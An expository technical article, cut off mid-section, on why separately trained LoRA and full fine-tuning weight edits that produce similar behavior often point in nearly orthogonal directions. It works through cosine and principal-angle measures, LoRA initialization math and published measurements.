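# Why independent edits producing identical behavior can point in nearly orthogonal weight directions

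## Weight edits, directions and what counts as the same behavior

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. It changes what the network does by changing its weights, the numbers the network uses to turn an input into an output. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight edit, written ΔW, which is a complete record of the change. Researchers treat an edit as an arrow in a space with one coordinate for each weight, and they compare two edits by the angle between the arrows. Separately trained edits that make a network behave almost identically often point in different directions, and can be nearly at right angles to each other. This is hard to reconcile with the common idea that a behavior corresponds to a direction that an engineer could find and remove.

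In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large multimodal model to predict the brain activity of people watching a television series. Between runs that differed only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, the changes in the model's predictions correlated at 0.934, but the cosine between the weight edits was 0.026. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and 0.026 corresponds to an angle of 88.5 degrees.

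### Weights, activations and edits

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector, which is a list of numbers, and outputs another. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by a weight matrix W, a table of numbers that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The vectors computed along the way are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, every layer also reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream.

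A direction can be in activation space or weight space. Activation space at a given layer has one coordinate for each number in that layer's vector, typically hundreds or thousands. Weight space has one coordinate for each weight, typically millions or billions. *Plato's Form* (2026), a paper on defending language models against hidden triggers, describes tools that work in each space. A task vector is in weight space. It is the difference between fine-tuned and original weights, and an engineer can add it to a network, scale it or subtract it. A steering vector is in activation space, and the engineer adds it to the activations while the network runs, without changing the weights.

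Weight edits are connected to directions in activation space. A layer with edited weights outputs Wx + ΔWx, so ΔWx is the change the edit makes to the layer's output. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, writes ΔW as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where v is a direction among the layer's inputs, u is a direction among its outputs, and σ is a strength. The more x points along v, the more of u the edit adds. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the u vectors to monitor fine-tuned models and calls them "behavioral vectors". One can compute them from the weights without running any inputs. Each u is a direction in the activation space of the layer's output, while the edit as a whole is a direction in weight space.

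Most of the evidence about the angles between edits comes from edits made with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) because retraining all 175 billion weights of the language model GPT-3 for every new task was too expensive. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and learns the edit as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. The rank r is the number of independent directions the edit can use. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns and r is 16, then A has 16 rows and 768 columns, and B has 768 rows and 16 columns. A reduces an input to 16 numbers, and B builds the layer's extra output from them. Together, A and B are called an adapter. They contain 24,576 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 numbers in W.

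LoRA usually starts with random numbers in matrix A and zeros in matrix B, so the edit starts at zero, but the random draw of A still determines much of the edit's direction (Ban and Ji, 2025, *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*). Since 2021, researchers have also used LoRA as a measurement tool. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains that full fine-tuning spreads its changes over all the weights, whereas LoRA concentrates them in a few directions that can be compared across runs.

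Giving an edit a single direction requires combining its matrices into one vector. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) trained adapters for image classification that edit 24 matrices of 768 by 768 in CLIP, a family of models that learn from images and their captions. They unrolled each ΔW into a list and joined the 24 lists end to end, always in the same order, to form one vector with D = 24 × 768² = 14,155,776 coordinates. Each coordinate refers to the same weight in every edit to the same network, and comparing edits would mean little otherwise.

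### Measuring the angle

For matrices, the ordinary inner product of vectors goes by the name of the Frobenius inner product. Multiply each entry of one edit by the matching entry of the other and add everything up:

⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = Σᵢⱼ (ΔW₁)ᵢⱼ (ΔW₂)ᵢⱼ = tr(ΔW₁ᵀ ΔW₂)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The length of an edit is ‖ΔW‖ = √⟨ΔW, ΔW⟩, and the cosine similarity is

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ / (‖ΔW₁‖ ‖ΔW₂‖).

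Doubling an edit does not change its cosine with other edits, so the constant factor that LoRA implementations put in front of BA drops out. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, compute the inner product of two adapters from their factors as tr[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)], which avoids building the full matrices. At rank 16, each bracketed product is only a 16 by 16 matrix.

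When edits span many matrices, the cosine between them can depend on how the matrices are combined. Kawamoto and colleagues add up the inner products over all matrices and divide once by the lengths of the whole vectors, so the matrices with the largest edits dominate. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, compute a separate cosine for each of 224 matrices and take the average, which counts every matrix equally. They warn that this average could hide alignment carried by a few matrices with large edits.

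An adapter file stores A and B rather than their product, which makes it tempting to compare A with A and B with B. That goes wrong, because the same edit has infinitely many factorizations. For any invertible r by r matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A),

since R and R⁻¹ cancel in the middle. Take rank 2, suppose the two rows of A are perpendicular, and let R be the matrix that swaps them. Swapping the columns of B at the same time leaves BA exactly as it was. But the cosine between the old A and the new A is 0. Anyone who compared the A matrices would conclude that the edit was at right angles to itself.

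Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, show that the ambiguity can make classifiers that read adapter weights less accurate. They trained classifiers to tell, from an adapter's weights alone, which facial attributes its training images had. Three standard networks given the raw factors reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) between 6 and 16. An earlier network designed to account for the ambiguity reached 49. Their own method first converts each adapter to its singular value decomposition, so that all factorizations of an edit look the same, and it reached 50.

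The choice of R changes the factors A and B but not the row space of A or the column space of B. Comparing those subspaces is therefore legitimate, and Ban and Ji do this when they compare A and B across seeds.

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest available among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and two r-dimensional subspaces have r of these angles. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the angles. Kim and colleagues average the squared cosines to get one overlap score, ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²/r. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and averages r/d for random ones in d dimensions, or between 0.5 and 1.8 percent for a random rank-16 adapter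 in their small language models. Pulici and colleagues report the square root of this score. Their measured value is 0.155, against a chance level of 0.051, and corresponds to only about 0.024 on the scale of Kim and colleagues.

Principal angles are a better measure than the cosine when two edits agree on the output side but not the input side, or the reverse. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, fine-tuned a language model with four billion weights on worked mathematics problems, using the same training objective with two seeds. The cosine between the edits ran from 0.07 at the lowest learning rate to 0.36 at the highest. At the lowest rate, the strongest output directions of the two edits agreed at 0.99 and the strongest input directions at 0.07. For edits of rank 1 with output directions u and input directions v, the cosine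 is exactly the product (u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂), and 0.99 × 0.07 is about 0.07. The real edits have a higher rank, but a mismatch on the input side is still enough to bring the cosine between the whole edits close to zero, even though both push the layer's output in nearly the same direction.

Principal angles are also a limited measure, because they ignore an edit's strength and sign. ΔW and −ΔW span the same subspaces, so every principal angle between them is zero, but they change the layer's output in opposite directions.

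### How small a cosine is small

Two arrows drawn at random in a plane have an average absolute cosine of about 0.64. In higher dimensions there is more room to be perpendicular, and the average falls. Watanabe and colleagues use the standard approximation for two random vectors in D dimensions:

expected |cos| ≈ √(2/(πD)).

The formula can be derived by fixing one vector and drawing the other at random with length 1. The squares of the random vector's D coordinates sum to 1, so each square is 1/D on average, and the coordinate along the fixed vector behaves like a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√D. Its average absolute value is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. For the CLIP adapters, with D = 14,155,776, the formula gives 0.000212.

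Two such edits with a cosine of 0.02 would therefore be nearly orthogonal, at an angle of 88.9 degrees, and the part of one edit that lies along the other would account for 0.04 percent of its squared length. But that cosine would also be almost a hundred times the size expected by chance, or 75 standard deviations from zero. Pulici and colleagues found the same pattern in 150 adapters, each trained on a different Wikipedia article. The average cosine between pairs was 0.0066, while cosines between random edits of the same shapes and rank would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.00002. Even the least similar of the 11,175 pairs was 192 standard deviations above zero, so nearly orthogonal edits can still be related.

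Measured cosines also vary a good deal from one experiment to another.

| Edits compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Two random vectors with 14,155,776 coordinates | 0.0002 | 89.99° |
| Adapters for different Wikipedia articles (Pulici and colleagues) | 0.0066 | 89.6° |
| Same data, different seeds, brain activity (Ying and colleagues) | 0.026 | 88.5° |
| Same data and objective, two seeds, mathematics (Nikolich and colleagues) | 0.07 to 0.36 | 86° to 69° |
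| Same network and task, different seeds, image classification (Watanabe and colleagues) | 0.424 | 65° |

The last row is a counterexample. Two edits 65 degrees apart are far from pointing the same way, but they are not nearly orthogonal. Near-orthogonality between seeds therefore occurs under some training conditions and not others, and any explanation has to allow for both.

### Three grades of "the same behavior"

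The other half of the puzzle is what "same" behavior means. It can mean at least three things, the weakest of which is the same score on a test. Adapters with the same score can still behave differently. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry to a competition on image understanding, two adapters trained on the same 2,000 items with different seeds both scored 0.039 but disagreed on 17 test items. Over twelve runs, 92.0 percent of the items came out right every time, 1.8 percent never did, and the other 6.2 percent depended on the run. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) find in *SeedLoRA* that adapters trained on one task with different seeds often have complementary strengths, and they fuse these adapters to make use of the differences.

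Scores also depend on the choice of test. When Pulici and colleagues put the source article in the prompt, an adapter trained on a different article recovered 82 percent of the improvement that the article's own adapter achieved over the original model. On fill-in-the-blank questions without the article, it recovered 2 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero. Both adapters improve how the model reads an article in the prompt, but they store different facts, so the first test alone could make them look nearly equivalent.

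A stronger standard is that two edits produce the same outputs on a set of inputs, compared item by item. Ying and colleagues' correlation of 0.934 is evidence of this kind. It compares changes relative to the unedited model, which is the right comparison because two edited versions of one network inherit much of their output from it and would agree to a fair extent even if the edits had nothing in common. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies directions in activation space, uses a finer comparison. It measures the distance between logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), to rule out that two interventions look equivalent only because the classifier that judges the text is too coarse to tell them apart.

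The strongest grade is the same function on all inputs. Testing cannot establish this, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts, so it has to be proved from the weights. For a deliberate rewriting such as (BR)(R⁻¹A), the proof takes one line because ΔW is unchanged. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) goes further and derives a similarity score between whole networks from their weights, without any data. The score equates an inner product in weight space with the average agreement of the two networks' activations over random Gaussian inputs. It applies to multilinear models, which compute their outputs using only multiplication and addition. Ordinary transformers are not multilinear because they also use other operations, such as the exponentials in attention. For separately trained edits to ordinary transformers, the evidence supports only the first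 two grades, which are matching scores and matching outputs on chosen inputs.

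## How a random starting point sets the direction of a low-rank edit

LoRA's random starting matrix A has no effect on the network's outputs while B is zero, but it restricts which edits training can reach. Different seeds normally produce different starting matrices, and the restriction can be tight enough to make the edits from two runs nearly orthogonal.

### The first training step

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix W. It has one entry for each weight, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows, so the edit that lowers the loss fastest points along −G. LoRA cannot make that edit directly because it only adjusts A and B. The chain rule gives their gradients, up to LoRA's constant scale factor:

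∂L/∂B = GAᵀ and ∂L/∂A = BᵀG.

While B is zero, the gradient for A is zero too, so the first step leaves A at its starting value A₀. B moves from zero to −ηGA₀ᵀ, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying the factors gives the first edit:

ΔW = −ηGA₀ᵀA₀.

The matrix A₀ᵀA₀ is d × d, where d is the number of inputs to the layer, but its rank is only r. When d is much larger than r, the rows of a random A₀ are nearly perpendicular to each other and nearly equal in length, so A₀ᵀA₀ is close to a multiple of a projection P, which keeps the part of a vector in the row space of A₀ and removes the rest. The first edit is therefore the full gradient step with most of its input directions removed, and the seed determines which ones remain.

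A can start to change at the second step, once B is no longer zero. If A hardly changed, the edit would be BA₀ throughout training, so every row would be a combination of the r rows of A₀. B could still take any value, so the layer could add any output, but only in response to r random features of its input.

Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, compared this default with the reverse, in which B is random and A is zero. The first edit is then −ηB₀B₀ᵀG, so the randomness is on the output side. They found that the default performs better on average. Their analysis suggests that the default tolerates larger learning rates before the outputs become unstable.

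### The expected cosine between two seeds

Suppose two runs have the same gradient G but different random matrices, so that their edits are proportional to GP₁ and GP₂. A random projection keeps r of the d dimensions and has no preference among them, so its average is (r/d)I, where I is the identity matrix. The two projections are independent, and the inner product picks up one factor of r/d from each:

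E⟨GP₁, GP₂⟩ = E tr(P₁GᵀGP₂) = (r/d)²‖G‖².

The squared length of an edit picks up only one factor, because projecting twice is the same as projecting once:

E‖GP₁‖² = E tr(GᵀGP₁) = (r/d)‖G‖².

The cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths, so

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) ≈ (r/d)² / (r/d) = r/d.

For r = 64 and d = 2,560, the formula gives a cosine of 0.025, or an angle of 88.6 degrees, which is close to the 0.026 measured in the brain-activity experiment. This is still about 80 times the cosine expected between two random matrices of that size, because both edits point partly along −G. By the same calculation, the cosine between either edit and the full gradient step is √(r/d), here 0.158, or 81 degrees. Each edit consists of a small part common to both and a much larger random part that is nearly orthogonal to the other edit's random part.

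The formula gives the average cosine. If one input direction dominates the gradient of a single matrix, the cosine varies around r/d with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For d = 2,560, that is 0.02, nearly as large as the average. The variation shrinks when the comparison covers many matrices. The choice of optimizer matters less. Adam, the usual one, rescales every entry of the gradient, and its first step keeps little more than the signs. For a rank-one gradient, this lowers the expected cosine to (2/π)(r/d), or 0.016 in the same example.

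### The same output through different random vectors

Nearly perpendicular edits can have the same effect because a layer multiplies an edit by particular inputs. Take a layer with four inputs, and suppose the training data contain the single input x = (1, 1, 1, 1), for which the output should change by some vector y. One run has the random row a₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0) and the other has a₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1). Both can reach the target, with the edits

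ΔW₁ = ½ya₁ᵀ and ΔW₂ = ½ya₂ᵀ.

Since a₁·x and a₂·x are both 2, each edit adds y to the output. But a₁·a₂ is 0, so the cosine between the edits is 0. On the new input (1, 1, 0, 0), the first edit still adds y and the second adds nothing, so the edits are equivalent only on some inputs.

The same construction works for any vector a that is not perpendicular to x, with the edit yaᵀ/(a·x). In 2,560 dimensions, two random choices of a are nearly perpendicular to each other. They are also nearly perpendicular to x, so the edit has to be longer to add y. The shortest edit that adds y has a along x, and an edit with a random a is typically around 50 times as long.

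A real layer has to handle many inputs. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, showed when the argument carries over. Suppose that the inputs to a layer all lie in a subspace of r dimensions, and write each one as x = Fn, where the r columns of F span the subspace and n is a list of r numbers. Let B\*A\* be an edit that someone has already trained, and let Q be a random r by d matrix. Then

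B\*A\*x = [B\*A\*F(QF)⁻¹]Qx

for every such input, because QF is an r by r matrix that almost certainly has an inverse. The bracket is a new B, and Q is the new A. Any random starting matrix therefore allows an edit with exactly the same effect on these inputs, without A ever moving. Inputs to real layers do not fit exactly into r dimensions, so a random A loses some information. How much it loses depends on how far the inputs spread outside their main directions.

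Zhu and colleagues also derived the best B for a frozen A in linear regression. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the resulting edit is the ideal edit multiplied by the projection QᵀQ. The first training step has the same form, so in this case the expected cosine is also r/d at the end of training.

### Freezing A altogether

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues used this analysis to argue that a random, untrained A should do nearly as well as a trained one. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to recognize paraphrases, using five random seeds. The B matrices came out similar across seeds, but the A matrices did not. When they trained on four different tasks from the same starting A, the A matrices stayed similar and the B matrices differed. Freezing B and training A worked less well than freezing A and training B. A random A discards part of the input, which may be redundant,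 whereas a random B limits changes in the layer's output to r random directions.

Other work from that period supports the practical claim. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) kept A frozen while several parties trained a model without pooling their data. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 91.84 percent with the usual random A, 92.16 percent with random perpendicular rows, and 91.50 percent with rows taken from the main directions of the original weights. These differences are too small to favor any choice. *LoRA-FA* (2023), which also freezes A, changed only the distribution of the random numbers and found a somewhat larger effect, with average scores of 75.6 for a bell curve and 74.9 for a uniform distribution. If many different choices of A give about the same accuracy, the task does little to determine the input side of the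 edit.

Researchers have since disagreed about how to use this asymmetry. *SEQR* (2025) gives many adapters one shared A, so that picking the right adapter for each input takes less computation. Ban and Ji argue for sharing B instead. They trained LLaMA2-7B on classification and on summarization, and found that the trained A matrices were similar only when the runs started from the same A. Earlier researchers had attributed such similarity across tasks to shared knowledge. In a test with eight parties, each with its own language task, sharing B averaged 66.3 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 44.3 for sharing A. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (Singh, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the observation that A stays relatively stable across tasks. It forces A's rows to be perpendicular unit vectors and rotates the B matrices into a common frame before merging them.

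### Where the r/d formula fails

The formula assumes that A does not move, but measured cosines are often much too large for that to be true. For the CLIP adapters of Watanabe and colleagues, with r = 16 and d = 768, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.021, but the measured cosine between seeds averaged 0.424. Kawamoto and colleagues report that this average covers 168 pairs, from seven versions of CLIP and eight tasks, and that random edits of the same rank and length had an average absolute cosine of 0.0003.

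The formula also fails for four adapters described in a Hugging Face model card, persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters*. The adapters make Llama-3.1-8B express more neuroticism, and they were trained with the same data and settings but different seeds. With r = 4 and d = 4,096, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.001, but the average over the six pairs was about 0.12. The principal angles averaged about 56 degrees, compared with around 88 degrees for random subspaces of that size. The card calls the adapters "genuinely independent solutions (near-orthogonal, similar magnitude)". They are close to orthogonal, at 83 degrees, but their cosine is more than a hundred times what we would expect with a frozen A. It is also higher than the cosine of about 0.03 between these adapters and others trained to reduce neuroticism.

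The average cosine of r/d assumes a simple gradient, and a trained B might give a higher cosine. But if A is frozen, the rows of each edit lie in a random r-dimensional subspace. Whatever the B matrices are, the cosine between two edits cannot exceed the cosine of the smallest principal angle between their subspaces. For random subspaces with r much smaller than d, this upper bound is about 2√(r/d).

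| Runs compared | r | d | r/d | Ceiling if A is frozen | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, learning rate 5×10⁻⁷ (Nikolich and colleagues) | 32 | 2,560 | 0.013 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Mathematics, learning rate 5×10⁻⁵ (Nikolich and colleagues) | 32 | 2,560 | 0.013 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Image classification, CLIP (Kawamoto and colleagues) | 16 | 768 | 0.021 | 0.29 | 0.424 |
| Neuroticism, Llama-3.1-8B (persona-shattering-lasr) | 4 | 4,096 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

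Three of the four measured values are above the ceiling. In those runs, either A moved enough to matter or the starting matrices were not independent, and nothing in the descriptions of the runs suggests that the matrices were dependent. Only the mathematics runs at the lowest learning rate are consistent with a frozen A, and even their agreement is about six times the r/d prediction.

### How far A has to move

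As A moves, it follows the gradient, which both runs share, and this raises the cosine between their edits. Kawamoto and colleagues study a simplified model in which G stays fixed while A and B change continuously. They prove that every run in this model acquires a positive component along −G, so the average cosine between seeds is positive. The proof does not establish how large that average is, and it does not extend to the final result of training with Adam.

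For a gradient of rank one, G = σuvᵀ, their equations are easy to solve, and the solution does give a size. A changes in only one way. Its component along v, the input direction that the gradient favors, grows by a factor C = cosh(σt), where t is the training time. With p = r/d, the expected cosine between two seeds becomes

cos ≈ pC² / (1 − p + pC²).

At the start, C is 1 and the formula gives r/d. As C grows, the cosine approaches 1 because both edits turn toward the same v.

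To reach 0.424 in the CLIP example, C has to be 5.9. Because v is only one direction out of 768, A as a whole moves by just (C − 1)/√d, or 18 percent of its length. The Llama adapters need C to be about 12, which moves A by 17 percent. For the mathematics runs at the lowest learning rate, 3 percent is enough. These figures are rough, since real gradients have more than one important direction and change as the loss falls, but a modest movement of A is clearly enough to make the r/d formula inaccurate.

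It is also easy to miss. In the CLIP example, 15 of the 16 directions in A's row space would stay unchanged, and the only one the edit uses would turn by 32 degrees toward v, so the overlap score between the old and new row spaces would still be 0.98 out of 1.

Ban and Ji compared an adapter for LLaMA2-7B at the second training step with the same adapter at the end of training. A had hardly changed, and most of its change was in the size of its columns. Nearly all the change in direction was in B. These results only weakly support a frozen A, because a movement of 17 percent spread over the whole matrix would turn a typical column by about 10 degrees. That would register as less than 0.02 on their scale for changes of direction, where 0 means no change and 1 means a right angle. *LoRA-FA* has evidence against a frozen A. In ordinary LoRA training of LLaMA3-8B, the entries of most A matrices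 started out uniformly distributed and drifted toward a bell curve, which can only happen if many entries move by a noticeable fraction of their original spread.

The training settings limit how far A can move. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) writes A after t steps as A₀ minus the learning rate times the sum of the Adam-normalized gradients. These gradients seldom exceed 1 by much, so an entry can move at most roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The usual software draws the entries of A₀ uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, so a typical entry has size 1/√(3d).

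Nikolich and colleagues compared the mathematics runs after 1,000 steps, when the limit is 0.04 times a typical entry at the lowest learning rate and 4.4 times at the highest. For CLIP adapters trained on handwritten digits for about 4,700 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it is 2.3 times. For the Llama adapters it is 7.5 times, because persona-shattering-lasr used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴ for about 340 steps. The measured cosines exceed r/d by factors of 6 for mathematics at the lowest rate, 20 for CLIP, 29 for mathematics at the highest rate and 123 for Llama. These factors rank in the same order as the limits. There are only four comparisons on three kinds of model, and the limits ignore learning-rate schedules and gradients that cancel over time. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if movement of A were responsible.

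The best direct evidence is a learning-rate experiment by Nikolich and colleagues, in which raising the learning rate alone brought the two seeds' edits closer together. A tenfold increase also changed the edit's direction. The edits at the two rates had a cosine of about 0.55, and the one at the higher rate was only three times as long. With A frozen and G fixed, a higher learning rate would lengthen the edit without changing its direction. They compared all runs at the same step, so the experiment cannot show whether longer training at a low rate would have the same effect. In the simplified model it would, because C depends on the total amount of training.

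The model also explains why the strongest output directions in the mathematics runs matched across seeds while the strongest input directions hardly did. The projection P acts on the input side of G and leaves u unchanged, so runs with different seeds should have the same output direction but different input directions.

### Runs that share a starting matrix

If two runs start from the same A, they have the same projection P, and the factor of r/d disappears. For gradients G₁ and G₂ the expected cosines are roughly

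cos(G₁, G₂) with the same A, and (r/d) cos(G₁, G₂) with different A.

Two edits trained from the same seed can therefore look far more alike than edits trained from different seeds. Nikolich and colleagues trained one adapter on all the worked solutions in their data and another only on those with correct answers. With the same seed, the cosine between the two edits was 0.996, far higher than the cosines between edits trained with the same objective from different seeds. They attribute part of this agreement to the shared starting point.

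Sharing A does not guarantee that edits agree. Nikolich and colleagues also trained adapters with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of a better and a worse solution. When one of these adapters had the same seed as the adapter trained on all solutions, the cosine between their edits was only about 0.06. The strongest input directions of such edits still matched at 0.66 to 0.70, as expected from a shared A, but the strongest output directions matched at only 0.11. The preference runs also used a learning rate ten times lower and far fewer examples, so the difference is not due to the objective alone.

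The CLIP adapters support the same conclusion. Kawamoto and colleagues compared adapters trained on the same network for different tasks and found an average cosine of 0.014, even though a third of the pairs had the same seed. For adapters trained on the same task but different versions of CLIP, the average was 0.0002. The value of 0.424 appeared only when both the network and the task were the same, so the two runs shared a gradient.

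That much agreement makes adapters harder to trace. Kawamoto and colleagues added several adapters together, compressed the sum, and tested whether it contained a particular adapter. They could tell perfectly when the adapter was simply missing. When they replaced it with one trained on the same network and task but with a different random seed, their best method recognized the original only 52 percent of the time, at a threshold meant to give 5 percent false alarms.

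### Merging seeds and forcing them to align

LoRA often falls short of full fine-tuning on mathematics and programming. Liu and colleagues designed SeedLoRA, which fuses adapters trained with different seeds, to close this gap. It outperformed single adapters and existing fusion methods on mathematics, programming and general instruction-following, and brought LoRA much closer to full fine-tuning. They argue that the gain comes from the adapters' complementary strengths. If so, the adapters have the same behavior only in the weak sense of similar scores, since adapters that gave the same output on every item would have no complementary strengths.

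The gain may also have a geometric explanation. In the frozen-A picture, every edit contains the same small part along −G and a different random part. A plain average keeps the common part and cancels much of the rest. For r = 64 and d = 2,560, the cosine with the full gradient step rises from 0.158 for one edit to about 0.31 for the average of four. The average can also have a rank of up to 256, which is closer to full fine-tuning. SeedLoRA may do something more elaborate than averaging, and both explanations could be true. A single adapter of rank 256 would be a useful comparison because it has the extra rank without the extra seeds.

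Training can also remove most of the angle between edits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, trained adapters on two sets of mathematics word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. Adapters trained independently had a cosine near zero in every layer, although the datasets differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. They then trained the adapters jointly with a common central edit W̄ and added a penalty of 1 − cos(ΔW, W̄) to the loss. Stronger penalties aligned the adapters more closely with the central edit, while average accuracy stayed about the same. So the tasks had good solutions that pointed in similar directions, but independent training had found others.

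## Whether edits made without that random start also diverge

Full fine-tuning has no matrix A. Two runs from the same checkpoint start with the same weights, and each can reach any edit, so any angle between their edits must come from another difference between the runs, such as the choice and order of the training data. The measured angles are still often large.

### Full fine-tuning with different seeds

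Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, without LoRA. The training data were instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles or Python code, and Altaf repeated each run with a second seed. Altaf also ran direct preference optimization twice on Qwen. The cosines below are in weight space and are averaged over all the attention and feed-forward matrices.

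| Full fine-tuning runs compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M | Training examples in common (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.189 | 0.420 | 19% |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.080 | 0.329 | 1% |
| Python code, two seeds | 0.083 | 0.337 | 6% |
| Preferences, two seeds | 0.084 | – | 16% |
| Python code, short run and long run | 0.448 | 0.676 | 97% |
| Wikipedia, normal and scrambled word order | 0.068 | 0.100 | 100% |
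| Two different kinds of data (instructions, Wikipedia, code) | 0.003 to 0.006 | 0.003 to 0.004 | – |

Runs with different seeds reached almost the same training loss, for example 2.23 and 2.24 for Qwen on Wikipedia, so they match only in the weak sense of having similar losses. Their edits are still 79 to 85 degrees apart for Qwen and 65 to 71 degrees apart for SmolLM2. LoRA's random matrix is therefore not the only cause of near-orthogonality.

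Altaf also drew a new sample of the data for each second seed, so changing only the data order would probably leave the edits closer together. On Qwen, the two code runs that shared 97 percent of their examples had a cosine of 0.448, even though one trained on more than twice as many tokens.

These cosines have a simple interpretation. Let M be the average edit over all the runs that could have happened, with every possible seed and sample. For two independent runs, the expected inner product is

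E⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = ‖M‖²,

so the cosine is about ‖M‖² divided by the average squared length of an edit. A cosine of 0.08 means that about 8 percent of an edit's squared length comes from the part common to all runs, and the other 92 percent is specific to one run.

Much of the run-specific part is probably accumulated noise. Each training step uses a small batch of examples, whose gradient differs from the gradient over all the data. Because Adam rescales the gradient, even a weight with no consistent gradient moves by about the learning rate η at each step. If those moves have random signs, the weight is about η√T from where it started after T steps. Altaf's learning rate peaked at 2×10⁻⁵, then fell along a cosine curve, which multiplies the distance by √(3/8).

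For Qwen's instruction run, with 1,840 steps and 358 million weights, this gives an estimated edit length of 9.9. Altaf measured 10.4. If every step had pushed each weight the same way, the length would have been about 350. For the preference runs, the estimate is 1.38 and the measured length is 1.37. SmolLM2's instruction edit has a length of 14.9, compared with an estimate of 9.3. That fits its higher cosine, since consistent movement makes an edit longer than a random walk would.

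### Reinforcement learning

The evidence for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, is less direct. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared two runs with different seeds and recorded which weights changed, but not the angle between the edits. Each run changed about 37 percent of the weights, and 60.5 percent of those changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 percent by chance. This overlap is compatible with a wide range of cosines between the edits. If all the changes were the same size, the cosine would be about 0.6 if the runs agreed on the sign of every shared change, and about zero if the signs were random.

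Rounding may partly explain the overlap. The models were in bfloat16, a number format with only 8 significant bits, which rounds away any change that is small relative to the weight. When Altaf first trained in this format, 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed. A change too small to alter a large weight can still alter a small one, and all runs from one checkpoint start with the same small weights. Different runs could therefore change the same weights even if their updates point in different directions. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) similarly reports that five reinforcement-learning runs from one model changed the same regions of the weight matrices despite using different data and algorithms.

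Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, measured cosines between edits in two pairs of publicly released models, one pair with 1.5 billion weights per model and the other with 7 billion. The models in each pair were trained from the same starting model by reinforcement learning on mathematics. In nearly every layer the two edits were almost orthogonal, and merging the 7-billion-weight models lowered their accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute the angles partly to the randomness of reinforcement learning, but the models also had different training recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the seed. They say that supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, converges on shared directions. Altaf's cosines don't support such a sharp contrast, because supervised edits from different data were nearly orthogonal too.

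Edits can also diverge when one is trained on fixed data and the other on data the model generates itself. Nikolich and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter with online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from solutions it has just written. The resulting edit had a cosine of 0.025 with the edit from supervised training on a fixed set of solutions, and was about a tenth as long. They conclude that their supervised edits agreed closely with one another partly because they were trained on the same solutions.

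### Intruder dimensions

Although full fine-tuning can also produce nearly orthogonal edits, LoRA edits have a different structure. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. They used the output-side vectors, which are directions in activation space. A singular vector y of the changed matrix is an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector xᵢ of the original matrix is below a threshold ε:

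maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε.

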